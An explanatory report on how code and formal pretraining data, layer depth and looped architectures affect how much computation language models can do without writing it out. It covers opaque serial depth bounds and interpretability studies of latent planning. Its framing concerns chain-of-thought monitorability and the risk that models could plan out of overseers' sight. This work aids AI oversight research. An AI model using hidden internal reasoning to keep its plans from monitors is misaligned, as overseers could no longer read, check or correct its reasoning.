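# How code and formal data in pretraining shape long-horizon internal computation in language models

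## Training data, forward passes and what counts as internal computation

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text by training on trillions of words. The training text comes from web pages, source code, mathematics, academic papers and other sources, and the pretraining mixture is the proportion of each. Many developers believe that including code improves a model's reasoning even on problems unrelated to programming.

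The belief that training on code builds long-horizon internal computation matters for AI safety as well as performance. When a model writes out its plan, people can read it and object. A model that could work through a long plan without writing any of it down would be harder to supervise. If training on code builds that ability, developers might be able to weaken it by changing the training data.

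### How a model produces text

Before a network can process text, a program splits the text into tokens, such as common words, fragments of words and punctuation marks. The tokens come from a fixed vocabulary. Beam, a model from the company Reflection, has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

Each token enters the network as a list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. In Beam, the list has 5,120 numbers and the stack has 52 layers. Each layer has two main steps. The first, attention, brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and the second transforms what has arrived at the current position. The layer adds the results to the numbers in the list, which then goes to the next layer. The numbers at any point are the model's activations, and they vary with the input. The weights, or parameters, which determine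 how each layer transforms its input, stay fixed once training ends.

After the last layer, the network turns the final list into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Each run is called a forward pass and yields one token, so an answer of 300 tokens takes 300 passes. Later passes can use activations from earlier positions through attention, so these carry over from one pass to the next along with the written text. But activations feed only into higher layers, so the number of layers limits how long a chain of dependent operations can be before the network has to produce a token.

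Training sets the weights. For every position in the training text, a program takes the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next and computes its negative logarithm. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, write the total as a sum over positions:

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

The loss is 0.69 when the model gives the right token a probability of one half, and 4.6 when it gives it a probability of one in a hundred. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the total loss. This objective has no term for reasoning, so if a model acquires some multi-step computation during pretraining, it does so because that computation makes certain tokens easier to predict. Code contains many such tokens. After the lines `x = 3` and `y = x + 4`, a transcript that shows the output of `print(y)`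 must continue with 7, and a model that has kept track of the two variables will predict this better than one that has only seen numbers follow print statements.

### The stages of training

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) divides a model's development into pretraining on next-token prediction and post-training, which trains the model to follow instructions. Developers now often divide it further. For example, *ZGCM-1* (2026) gives the data recipe for each stage of a fully open model with 7 billion parameters.

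General pretraining came first, on about 4.2 trillion tokens, with web text as the largest source. Then came mid-training on another 600 billion. The objective was still to predict the next token, but the data held more worked reasoning, instructions and records of software agents at work, and code and mathematics each made up close to 20%. (Some developers end pretraining with a cooldown, a short period in which they favour high-quality data and lower the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights.)

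The next stage was supervised fine-tuning on 4.9 million example conversations and agent records. Some example answers contained a full chain of reasoning before the result, and others gave only the result. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model made several attempts at each problem, and training raised the probability of the attempts that scored better than the rest. An attempt at a mathematics problem earned a reward if the final answer was correct, regardless of how the model reached it.

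These later stages can be very large. Reflection's reinforcement learning for Beam generated more than 100 million attempts over four weeks. An ability in a finished model may therefore come from any stage, so testing a claim about pretraining data requires comparing models that either skipped the later stages or went through identical ones.

### Kinds of formal data

Formal data is text that follows explicit rules. Some kinds contain much more ordinary language than others.

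| Kind | What it contains | One-line sample |
|---|---|---|
| Pure code | Standalone programs without comments or explanation | `def area(w, h): return w * h` |
| Code-text data | Code mixed with explanation, as in notebooks and question-and-answer pages | To get the last item of a list, write `items[-1]`, because negative positions count from the end. |
| Mathematical text | Derivations and worked problems in prose and ordinary notation | Since 3x + 2 = 14, we have 3x = 12, and so x = 4. |
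| Machine-checkable proofs | Proofs in a language such as Lean, where a computer verifies every step | `theorem t (n : Nat) : n + 0 = n := rfl` |
| Procedural data | Meaningless sequences that a simple algorithm generates | `( [ ( ] ) )` |

Yamaguchi and colleagues give the bracket sequence as an example of a formal language in which every bracket must close but pairs of different types may overlap. In another of their tasks, a sequence such as 1 2 2 is followed by the same sequence without the duplicate, 1 2. Neither contains facts about the world, which makes procedural data useful for separating the effect of structure from the effect of content.

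Real collections of code are much less pure than the table suggests, so an experiment that adds "code" to a mixture will usually add a fair amount of English about code too. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, kept the natural-language comments and quoted text in their source files. They suspect that having code next to a description of what it does may be an important part of what helps. Their web text probably contained some code as well. Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2024), in *To Code, or Not To Code?*, used 139 billion tokens of programs and a separate set of 21.4 billion tokens of "code-adjacent" data: notebooks, Stack Exchange threads and GitHub commits.

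### How much code and mathematics real mixtures contain

The share of code in training data has grown over time. Aryabumi and colleagues put it at 4.5% for Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, and 17% for Llama 3 a year later. Meta itself reported the 17% figure, but the 4.5% figure is less certain. Meta broke the Llama 2 data down by language only, and *MEXA* (2024), which reproduces that breakdown, notes that an "unknown" category of 8.38% consists partly of code. The 4.5% figure may have been carried over from the original Llama, for which Meta had published that share of GitHub code.

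For three open models, Yamaguchi and colleagues collected the shares that the developers reported. These cover the first and longest stage of pretraining.

| Model | Part of training | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (2023) | Pretraining | 4.5% (uncertain) | Not published |
| Llama 3 (2024) | Pretraining | 17% | 25% (mathematics and reasoning) |
| SmolLM3 (2025) | First stage | 12% | 3% |
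| OLMo 3 (2025) | First stage | 7.1% | 3.4% |
| Marin 8B (2025) | First phase | 6.1% | 1.3% |
| Beam (2026) | Pretraining | 35.5% | 23.9% (all STEM) |

In Beam, code is the largest category, just ahead of English web text at 35.0%. The amount of code in training data has risen faster than its share. By the figures above, Llama 2 was trained on roughly 80 billion tokens of code and Llama 3 on about 2.7 trillion, a thirtyfold increase. Reflection trained Beam on 8.4 trillion, making a little more than two passes on average over 3.6 trillion distinct tokens.

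The figures in the mathematics column should be compared cautiously because developers define the category differently. Meta's 25% includes general reasoning, and Reflection's 23.9% includes science and engineering. A figure for one stage also may not represent all of pretraining. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* describes three stages with changing proportions, and the 12% applies only to the first 8 trillion of 11.2 trillion tokens. The proportions can change abruptly. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) says that web text in the Korean model's training data fell from 69.9% in the first stage to 25.8% in the second, while code rose from 8.6% to 18.8%. Code then fell back below 10% for the rest of pretraining.

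For most models, nobody outside the developer can draw up such a row. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) audited the documentation of 41 open-weight and open-source releases up to August 2026, and only three met its criterion for reporting the mixture by domain. All three came from projects that also publish their code and data. Researchers who need a mixture for other models have to guess. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026), whose estimates cover the Chinese model Qwen3.8 among others, works through six assumed mixtures and reports the spread.

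### Where the belief about code came from

Developers were training general-purpose models on code before anyone had made much of a case for it. Aryabumi and colleagues list PaLM, Gopher and BLOOM as early models that were trained on some code though they were not designed for programming. They describe the view that code helps as an "anecdotal consensus" among practitioners.

The best-known argument for that view appeared in December 2022, in an online essay by Yao Fu, Hao Peng and Tushar Khot, which later papers usually cite as Fu and Khot. They were trying to explain why OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models had abilities that the original GPT-3 lacked, including chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate reasoning before its answer. *Code*, a post in the newsletter Interconnects, quotes their argument, which works by elimination. The original GPT-3 had not trained on code and could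 not do chain of thought. A later version, text-davinci-001, had been instruction-tuned (fine-tuned on examples of instructions and good responses) and could do it only poorly, so instruction tuning was probably not the cause. The model code-davinci-002, which had trained on a large amount of code, did it well, as did Google's PaLM, whose training data was 5% code. That left code as the "number one suspect". Fu and colleagues also offered the intuition that writing a procedure resembles solving a task step by step, and that object-oriented programming resembles breaking a complex task into simpler ones.

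The conjecture was reasonable, and those who proposed it treated the matter as open. Interconnects calls the evidence circumstantial. The models being compared differed in many ways besides code. PaLM was about three times the size of GPT-3, and, as *Reading Notes of How does GPT Obtain its Ability?* remarks, code-davinci-002 was very likely not built from the original GPT-3. Petty and colleagues explain why comparisons between finished models rarely settle such a question: companies often keep the relevant details private, and even matched pairs such as Llama 2 and Code Llama differ in the total amount of training data as well as in code, because the developer made the code version by training the ordinary one further.

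*At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023) reports gains from mixing code into pretraining, but Petty and colleagues calculate that the model with code trained on more tokens, about 42 billion compared with about 26.5 billion for the text-only models. Later studies have better controls and more mixed results. In January 2026, Twist, Yang and colleagues still described it as an open question which properties of code contribute to reasoning.

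The 2022 argument by Fu and colleagues was mainly about written reasoning. Even if they were right that code taught models to write out their steps, it would not follow that code also taught models to carry out more steps without writing them out.

### Answers, written reasoning and internal computation

Suppose someone asks a model for the value of (7 − 3) × 6 + 5. The model may reply "29" at once. Any arithmetic then happened in the activations, though the model may have done none and simply reproduced an answer from its training data. Or the model may write 7 − 3 = 4, then 4 × 6 = 24, then 24 + 5 = 29. The text then holds the intermediate results, and the network performs only one easy operation at a time. *emergent reasoning* (2026) compares writing out the steps to working through a long expression on scratch paper.

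When a model gives the same correct answer with and without written reasoning, its internal computation differs. Internal computation here means processing in the activations that the model does not write out as text. This processing continues while the model writes. While producing one step, the model may already represent a later one.

Most benchmarks score only the model's answer. Meta, for instance, tested Llama 3 with and without written reasoning on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The largest model scored 87.3% when it answered directly after seeing five examples and 88.6% when it reasoned in writing with no examples. The smallest scored 69.4% and 73.0%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Meta reported results only with written reasoning. A higher GSM8K score after a change in training data could mean that the model writes more useful steps, makes fewer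 errors within each step or interprets the questions correctly more often. None of these requires a longer computation between one token and the next.

Tests that don't let a model write out its steps give better evidence about its internal computation, but the evidence is still limited. Aryabumi and colleagues score their reasoning suite of 11 benchmarks by accuracy, with no examples in the prompt. Many of the questions ask the model to pick the more sensible ending for a story or the right answer to a science question, without writing out any steps. A gain on such a test reflects some change inside the network. But few of these questions require a long chain of dependent steps, and a model can improve by knowing more facts or picking up on cues in the wording.

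Arithmetic comes closer. In one multiple-choice task that Petty and colleagues used, the model has to find 697 times 205. The full multiplication takes several operations, but a model could skip it and rule out every option that does not end in 5. Training can also make it hard to distinguish longer silent computation from better knowledge of the methods. The ZGCM-1 developers found that including written reasoning in fine-tuning made the model more accurate when it answered directly, and either could explain the improvement.

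Showing that a kind of training data lengthens internal computation requires problems with a known number of dependent steps and no shortcut to the answer. The model must answer without writing anything first, and it must stay accurate over more steps than an otherwise identical model trained without that data. The evidence would be much stronger if the experimenter could also find the intermediate results in the activations and change the answer by altering them.

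## How much a transformer can compute between written tokens

Activations feed only into higher layers, so the number of layers limits how long a chain of dependent operations the model can run before it emits a token. Attention to earlier positions doesn't lengthen the chain, because a result from layer 30 at one word can feed only layer 31 and above at the next. In a 52-layer model such as Beam, no chain passes through more than 52 layers between written tokens, however long the prompt is.

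Writing a token lifts this limit. The token leaves the top of the network and re-enters at the bottom, so all 52 layers can work on whatever it records. Over an answer of 300 tokens, a chain can run through 300 × 52 = 15,600 layers, provided the tokens carry the intermediate results. But one token from Beam's vocabulary of about 152,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, far less than the 5,120 numbers in the activations can hold, and a model usually needs several tokens to record one step.

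*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper on AI safety by Tomek Korbak and others, argues that if a task needs a long enough series of dependent steps, a transformer has to put some of them into its written reasoning, where people can read them.

### Measuring the limit

The number of layers is only a rough measure, because developers define layers differently and some layers involve more successive operations than others. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) uses a more exact measure from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require.

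They break the network's calculation into a circuit of simple operations, called gates. A gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding them, multiplying them or taking the larger, or applies a fixed function to one number. The depth of the circuit is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output. Gates that don't depend on one another can work at the same time, so depth measures how many steps must happen one after another. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but a depth of only three, because the circuit can add four pairs at once, then two pairs of the results, then the last pair. In general, adding n numbers takes a depth of log₂ n, rounded up.

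Different circuits can compute the same function, and the depth of the function f is that of the shallowest:

depth(f) = min over circuits C of (length of the longest path in C)

The minimum covers only circuits whose size is at most polynomial in the number of the network's weights. Without this limit, a huge table listing the right output for every possible input would count as a shallow circuit.

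Opaque serial depth applies this to the stretches of computation that people cannot read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mark certain points in the computation as interpretable. In an ordinary language model, these are the input and output tokens. Each marked point is a function of the marked points before it, and the opaque serial depth is the largest depth among these functions.

The smallest example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Every hidden unit ends with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

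| Part of the network | Multiply by weights | Add the results | ReLU | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The first layer has a single input, so it has nothing to add. The later parts each add four numbers, which takes two steps. The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Doubling both hidden layers to eight units would add one step to each sum, for a total of 11, while a third hidden layer of four units would add four steps, for a total of 13. In large models too, adding layers increases depth much more than adding width does.

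Brown-Cohen and colleagues did the same calculation by hand for Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google. T is the number of tokens in the context.

| Model | Layers | Bound on depth | Bound at full context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

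In the 27B model, 52 of the 62 layers attend to a fixed-length window. The other ten attend to the whole context, and each of them adds up T numbers twice, which gives the term 20 log₂ T. Doubling the length of the text therefore adds 20 steps to a total of more than 11,000.

### Why these are upper bounds

Finding the shallowest circuit for a real network is probably intractable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues report the depth of one circuit that computes the network. This is an upper bound, and the minimum depth may be much lower. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) lower the bound for Gemma 3 1B from 4,490 to 1,954 without changing the model. They allow a gate to compute any function of two 32-bit values, which lets them merge successive operations and pack two of Gemma's 16-bit numbers into one value. They also run some operations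 in parallel.

The unit used to measure depth matters even more, so depths are comparable only when they are computed the same way. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, an essay from September 2026, cites an estimate by the researcher Fabien Roger that a forward pass of GPT-3 takes about 400 serial operations. That is far below the figure for the smallest Gemma, even though GPT-3 has 96 layers.

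A depth of 11,662 works out at nearly 190 steps per layer, and most of these steps add up long lists of numbers, chiefly to multiply matrices and to keep the activations at a standard scale. The figure is therefore not a count of reasoning steps, and a whole layer may contribute one useful inference or none. In an extreme case, the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Sheffield and colleagues trace 12,200 steps to a routine that repeatedly rescales small tables of 16 numbers. The routine has no learned parameters, so it could not be carrying out a hidden plan, and they attribute the model's high score to a flaw in their definition.

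### Architectures that allow longer chains

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also work out how depth grows in other designs. In the table, L is the number of layers, D is the length of the list of activations, T is the total number of tokens, and K is the number of reasoning steps before the answer. O(…) leaves out constant factors.

| Design | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | O(L (log T + log D)) |
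| Recurrent network | O((L + T) log D) |
| Reasoning in continuous activations | O(L K (log T + log D)) |
| Unreadable memory that persists between queries | No bound in terms of L, T and D |

A recurrent network passes an internal state from each token to the next within the same layer. A chain of computation can therefore move along the text without using up layers, so its maximum length grows in proportion to the length of the text. With L = 60 layers and T = 100,000 tokens, the chain can have about L + T = 100,060 steps.

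Some newer recurrent designs, such as Mamba, are much shallower than this suggests. Sheffield and colleagues point out that Mamba's state updates have a mathematically equivalent parallel form, so its depth is only moderately greater than a transformer's.

Some models reason in continuous activations instead of written tokens. COCONUT, a method from Meta, feeds the network's final activations back in as the next input. If nobody can read these vectors, every reasoning step adds the depth of a full pass, so a thousand steps give a thousand times that depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether such vectors might be partly readable.

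A looped transformer is a milder departure that runs some of its layers several times before emitting a token. Repeating the whole stack k times multiplies the depth by k, so 60 layers run twice are about as deep as 120 layers run once. But with a looped model, a developer may be able to increase the number of loops after training. Researchers have run Huginn, a small looped model, with as many as 64 loops.

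### What complexity theory implies for planning

A forward pass through a fixed number of layers corresponds to a circuit whose depth stays constant or grows with the logarithm of the input length, depending on the assumptions. Computer scientists widely believe that circuits this shallow and of reasonable size cannot solve every problem that an ordinary step-by-step program solves efficiently. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that planning is thought to be one of the problems these circuits cannot solve. They cite a 1987 result on Markov decision processes, a standard model in which each action leads to a new situation with known probabilities and the planner seeks the choices that bring the most reward.

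If the conjectures hold, then for any given transformer there are planning problems too large to solve in one pass, and a model allowed to write out its work can solve larger ones. But the theorem is about problems that grow without limit, so it can't be used to predict the size at which a particular model will fail. It also concerns solving every case exactly, whereas a model might solve the common cases, find a plan that is good enough, or recall one from its training data. Experiments are needed to determine whether real models plan within a pass.

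The researcher Geoffrey Irving doubts that depth bounds of the usual size offer much protection. According to an account quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, he asked experts in circuit complexity, who agreed that a bound is of real use only if it is very low. Irving calls a depth in the hundreds "a fake bound". The essay assumes he meant hundreds of layers, since existing models already exceed a hundred serial operations. Even on that reading, the theory gives no reason to think that a plan worth worrying about needs more steps than a current model has.

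### What counts as readable

Any figure for opaque depth depends on which points count as interpretable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues admit that this takes judgment. Sheffield and colleagues, working at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, propose a rule that people can apply before a model is trained. A token counts as a readable bottleneck under three conditions:

- Pretraining taught the model to produce such tokens by imitating material that people can understand.
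- Nobody has since enlarged the set of possible outputs, for instance with invented tokens or continuous vectors.
- Nobody has altered the model so that it treats the tokens as another kind of data, such as an encoding of its own activations.

Sheffield and colleagues count code as human-understandable, along with structured data files, images and audio, because the model first learned those symbols from things that people made and can interpret. A model that writes a short program to work out its next move is therefore reasoning in a human-understandable form, just as it would be in English. A new vocabulary that the model develops during training does not qualify, even though its tokens are equally discrete.

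The rule is permissive in that the depth stays the same even if reinforcement learning gradually turns a model's written reasoning into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues accept this so that the measure depends only on the design and the training recipe, and they recommend testing legibility separately.

For a standard transformer they give an approximate formula, in which d is the length of the activation list and S the length of the context, with each logarithm rounded up:

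depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

For a model with 60 layers, 4,000 activations and a context of a million tokens, the total is 60 × (48 + 20 + 17) = 5,100. Doubling the number of activations adds 240, and doubling the number of layers adds 5,100.

Sheffield and colleagues found that depth in open-weight models closely follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. None of the models that reason in ordinary text had a depth above 17,000. Depth has risen roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters active for each token. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and developers keep splitting it between model size and data in the same way, depth would rise by about 22% a year and double every three to four years. Kimi K3, which uses a form of recurrence, is deeper than expected for its size.

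Even slow growth in depth may matter. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* discusses a study, which its author worked on, of how long a task models can complete without written reasoning, measured by the time a person needs. In that study, having 1.3 times as many layers was associated with a doubling of task length, but the experiments had several confounders and the author has little confidence in the exact figure.

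### What OpenAI has disclosed

In early September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model partly as a looped transformer. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* (Kahn, 2026) describes the alarm that followed. Some of that alarm rested on a misunderstanding. A looped model does more computation between tokens, but it still emits tokens and can still write out a chain of thought.

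Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X that the depth of the computation graph for the company's frontier models at the time, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* reproduces his post.

That rules out a design like COCONUT running for thousands of steps. It leaves much open, because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's architecture and the post does not explain how the company counted. Sheffield and colleagues think it plausible that OpenAI's models just before Astra were somewhat shallower than GPT-4. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that the statement would also be true of a model with a "dial" that is set low for now but that OpenAI could easily turn up.

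In its *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), Redwood Research asks companies to publish the depth of all their near-frontier models, including internal prototypes, and to have outsiders verify it. Ideally, companies would state this depth as a multiple of an open-weight model's depth, computed by the same method, so that anyone could check the reference point.

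### What training data can change

None of the formulas above contains a term for training data, so the same bound applies to two models with the same architecture even if one was trained on no code and the other on trillions of tokens of it. Training data can only affect how much of the available depth a model uses, and on what kinds of problems.

Training data seems able to affect how much reasoning a model does between written tokens. Sheffield and colleagues mention a 2024 training method that teaches a model to do several steps of its written reasoning within a single forward pass. The steps move from the text into the activations, although the network gets no deeper.

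OpenAI sees a broader trend in the same direction. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, writes that as pretraining has improved, models have become "much smarter even without using verbalized reasoning at all". OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that base models reason better without a chain of thought as their perplexity falls, that is, as they get better at predicting text. Some architectural changes also help. But more computing power, larger models and better data can all lower perplexity, so these findings do not show what code in particular contributes.

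Answering (7 − 3) × 6 + 5 without writing intermediate steps takes three dependent operations. That is few for a network with dozens of layers, but the model still has to learn to use one layer's result in a later layer. Practice at following variables through a program might teach it to do this. Training can also shorten the problem. A model that has memorised 4 × 6 can recall the product instead of calculating it, which raises its score without any longer internal computation.

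The same reasoning applies to removing data. A model pretrained without code may use less of its depth, but it still has all its layers, and later training could put them to use.

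## Evidence that language models plan ahead internally

A network with dozens of layers can do a fair amount of computation between written tokens, but it could use all of it to predict the next token. Planning ahead would mean using some of it to prepare for later words. Researchers have mostly looked for this in small, artificial cases where a later word constrains an earlier one. English articles are the simplest case, because a writer needs some idea of the next word before choosing "an".

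### Two conditions for latent planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, define latent planning as planning that a model does in its activations without writing the plan out. The model must have an internal representation of a planned word or concept, and the representation must meet two conditions:

- **Forward planning:** it causes the model to produce the planned word at a later position, more than one token ahead.
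- **Backward planning:** it also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare the way for the planned one.

Two sentences illustrate the difference. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", the activations at "Texas" may already represent Austin, and removing that representation may stop the model from writing "Austin" two tokens later, which would be forward planning. But "is" would follow "The capital of Texas" whatever the capital was, so the Austin representation probably doesn't help produce it. In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", by contrast, the choice of "an" depends on the word after it.

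### Why decoding a future word is not enough

Most earlier work on planning used probes. A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations to predict something about the text, such as a word the model will write several tokens later. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the later word, but not that the model uses it. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, though the task needs no planning.

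They also repeated an earlier probing study and added an intervention. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduces a new animal. From the activations at the end of the prompt, a probe could often predict which of four common animals would appear. For Llama-3 8B, the probe's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.6 to 0.7 out of 1. They then replaced all the activations at that position, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the plan had been stored there, the model should have switched to that animal. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases, and usually the animal didn't change. The words before the animal also gave little sign of preparation. For example, one story introduced "a small, curious fox", but those adjectives fit many other animals.

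*Before the Choice* (2026) lists several reasons why a decoder might recover, from a model's activations, a continuation that the model has not written. The model may have computed the consequences of its options, or it may have encoded only facts about the situation from which those consequences follow. The decoder may also have learned to reconstruct the answer by itself. More than one of these explanations can be true at once.

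### Choosing between "a" and "an"

For their main experiments, Hanna and Ameisen used five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Their test set had 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 353 calling for "a" and 105 for "an". Claude 4 Sonnet generated the descriptions, and the researchers filtered them by hand and rewrote some. Each prompt began with a completed example, such as the one about a biologist, followed by an unfinished sentence such as "Someone who handles financial records is".

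All five models chose "a" correctly more than 80% of the time, which is easy because "a" is much more common than "an". The two smallest models never chose "an". The 4B and 8B models chose it correctly some of the time, and only the 14B model did so more than 80% of the time.

A second task shows that the smaller models failed despite having the knowledge they needed. The prompt described some animals, removed a few and ended with "Now, there", so the model had to choose "is" or "are" before giving the number left. Small models got the number right even when the experimenters supplied the wrong verb. When they chose the verb themselves, they wrote things like "there are 1 dog". They could do the subtraction but did not use the result in time to choose the verb.

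The researchers used transcoders to find out what the larger models were doing. A transcoder is an auxiliary network that imitates the second step of a layer using a large set of features, here 163,840 per layer. Only a few features are active at once, and each ideally responds to a single concept. At the word "is", the 14B model had active features for accountants and accounting, which activated other features that promote "an".

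The researchers then changed the planning features directly. Setting them to zero in cases where a model had chosen the right article made that article less likely. If the model had chosen the wrong article, multiplying the features by five made the right one much more likely. Both effects appeared almost only when the right article was "an". A model can get "a" right by default, without planning. Multiplying randomly chosen features did not improve performance.

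The planned word seems to act largely through intermediate features that select the article. When Hanna and Ameisen boosted the planning features while holding all the others fixed, most of the effect disappeared. This counts against the simpler explanation that the accountant feature promotes "an" directly because the two often occur together. The process is a short chain of dependent steps inside one forward pass, and they could change the output by changing an early step. The model might instead treat "an accountant" as a single unit, but they argue that this is much less plausible for "is 1 dog left", where they found the same pattern.

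The multiplying intervention also worked on the 4B and 8B models, which suggests they have a weaker version of the same mechanism. When these models failed on "an", far fewer planning features were active than when they succeeded.

Results in other languages were more mixed. On a Spanish version of the task, where models had to choose between "el" and "la", no model got more than 60% of the "la" cases right, and the researchers found few planning features to alter. In Chinese, a number needs a measure word that fits the noun after it, somewhat like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". When the researchers replaced the features for one planned noun with those for another, the measure word changed to match in 20% to 52% of cases. The rate was generally higher in larger models, but the test had only ten sentences.

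### Rhyming couplets

All these tasks involve planning about one word ahead. Rhyming verse allows a longer test, since a poet who wants to end a line on a particular word can use the whole line to prepare for it.

The best-known example comes from a 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku by researchers at Anthropic. They gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which differs in construction as well as ending. They also injected features for an unrelated word into 25 poems, and the line ended on the injected word in 70% of cases. Both conditions for latent planning seem to hold here. But the researchers found features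 for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model was not always planning or because the method missed some features.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, object that the evidence covers a handful of persuasive examples from one closed model, which outsiders cannot check. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using a much simpler intervention. To change the rhyme from A to B, they averaged the activations at the end of lines that rhyme with each and took the difference:

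steering vector = 1.5 × (mean activation for rhyme B − mean activation for rhyme A)

They then added this vector at a single token near the end of the first line. Without steering, Gemma 2 9B followed "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

To check for backward planning, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second line, then had the model fill in the missing word without steering. If the model had chosen the rest of the second line to fit the rhyme, it should find a word from the right rhyme family more often than chance. All 23 models did. Lines written under steering toward a new rhyme led to that rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to the original one. Steering also changed the choice between "a" and "an"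 in answers to questions in all 23 models. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal and present in models from 1 billion parameters up.

In contrast, Hanna and Ameisen found little sign of a plan when their Qwen-3 models began the second line of a couplet. Near the end of that line, features that detect the approaching end of a line became active and made the model attend back to the first line, from which it retrieved the rhyming sound. Altering the rhyme features at the end of the first line did change the final word of the second. In the 14B model, about 40% of lines then ended on the new rhyme, compared with about 60% correct rhymes without any intervention. The words in between also changed, but not in a way that made the new rhyme easier to reach. The larger models planned forward but showed no strong backward planning.

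Part of the disagreement comes from the tests. Maar and colleagues count any shift towards the right article as backward planning, while Hanna and Ameisen require the model to choose the right article consistently, so a 4B model with a weak mechanism can pass the first test and fail the second. For the couplets, Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model towards the new rhyme while comparing the two versions of the line, which may have hidden a modest difference between the versions. Their rule for finding rhyme features also missed many of those features. The fill-in test avoids both problems, but a line can pass it with very little preparation. For example, if the model writes "in the" just before the end, "night" is already a likely ending.

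Hanna and Ameisen found some local planning of this kind. In a few couplets, a feature represented a specific upcoming word, and boosting the "night" feature in ordinary prose turned "She saw a cat and started to follow it" into "She saw a cat in the night". Larger models did this more often. But even in the 14B model, only about 10% of the steered outputs contained the word, stayed coherent and adapted the preceding phrase to fit. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that forward planning develops before backward planning, and that planning several tokens ahead is rare in models up to this size.

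### Where the rhyme is stored

Couplets are also hard to interpret as evidence of planning because the first line stays in the context, and the model can at any point look up the word it has to rhyme with. Steering at that word could therefore change the ending without showing that the model had formed a plan.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compare the rhyme word with the line break after it. They studied 14 models from three families, the largest with 70 billion parameters, and trained probes to predict the word that ends the second line, on average eight tokens after the line break. The probes did well at the line break, and did better there than at the next position by a margin that grew with model size. In ordinary prose, probes predicted a word eight tokens ahead no better than guessing from word frequency.

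Then they replaced the activations at one position with activations from a similar line that had a different rhyme. For example, they ran the model on a line ending in "fright" but inserted activations from the same line ending in "fear". One model then finished the couplet with "and hoped that someone would appear". The table shows the share of completions that used the inserted rhyme when the researchers replaced the activations in every layer.

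| Model | Layers | Replaced at the rhyme word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 64 | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 62 | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80 | 75% | 2% |

Of the models Ma and Rui tested, only Gemma 3 27B used the rhyme information stored at the line break. Around layer 30, control over the rhyme shifted from the rhyme word to the line break, and Ma and Rui traced almost all of this shift to five attention heads, the units that carry information between positions. The other models relied on the rhyme word throughout, even when a probe could find the rhyme at the line break. Maar and colleagues also found a pronounced effect at the line break in Gemma 3 27B and in the much smaller Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test.

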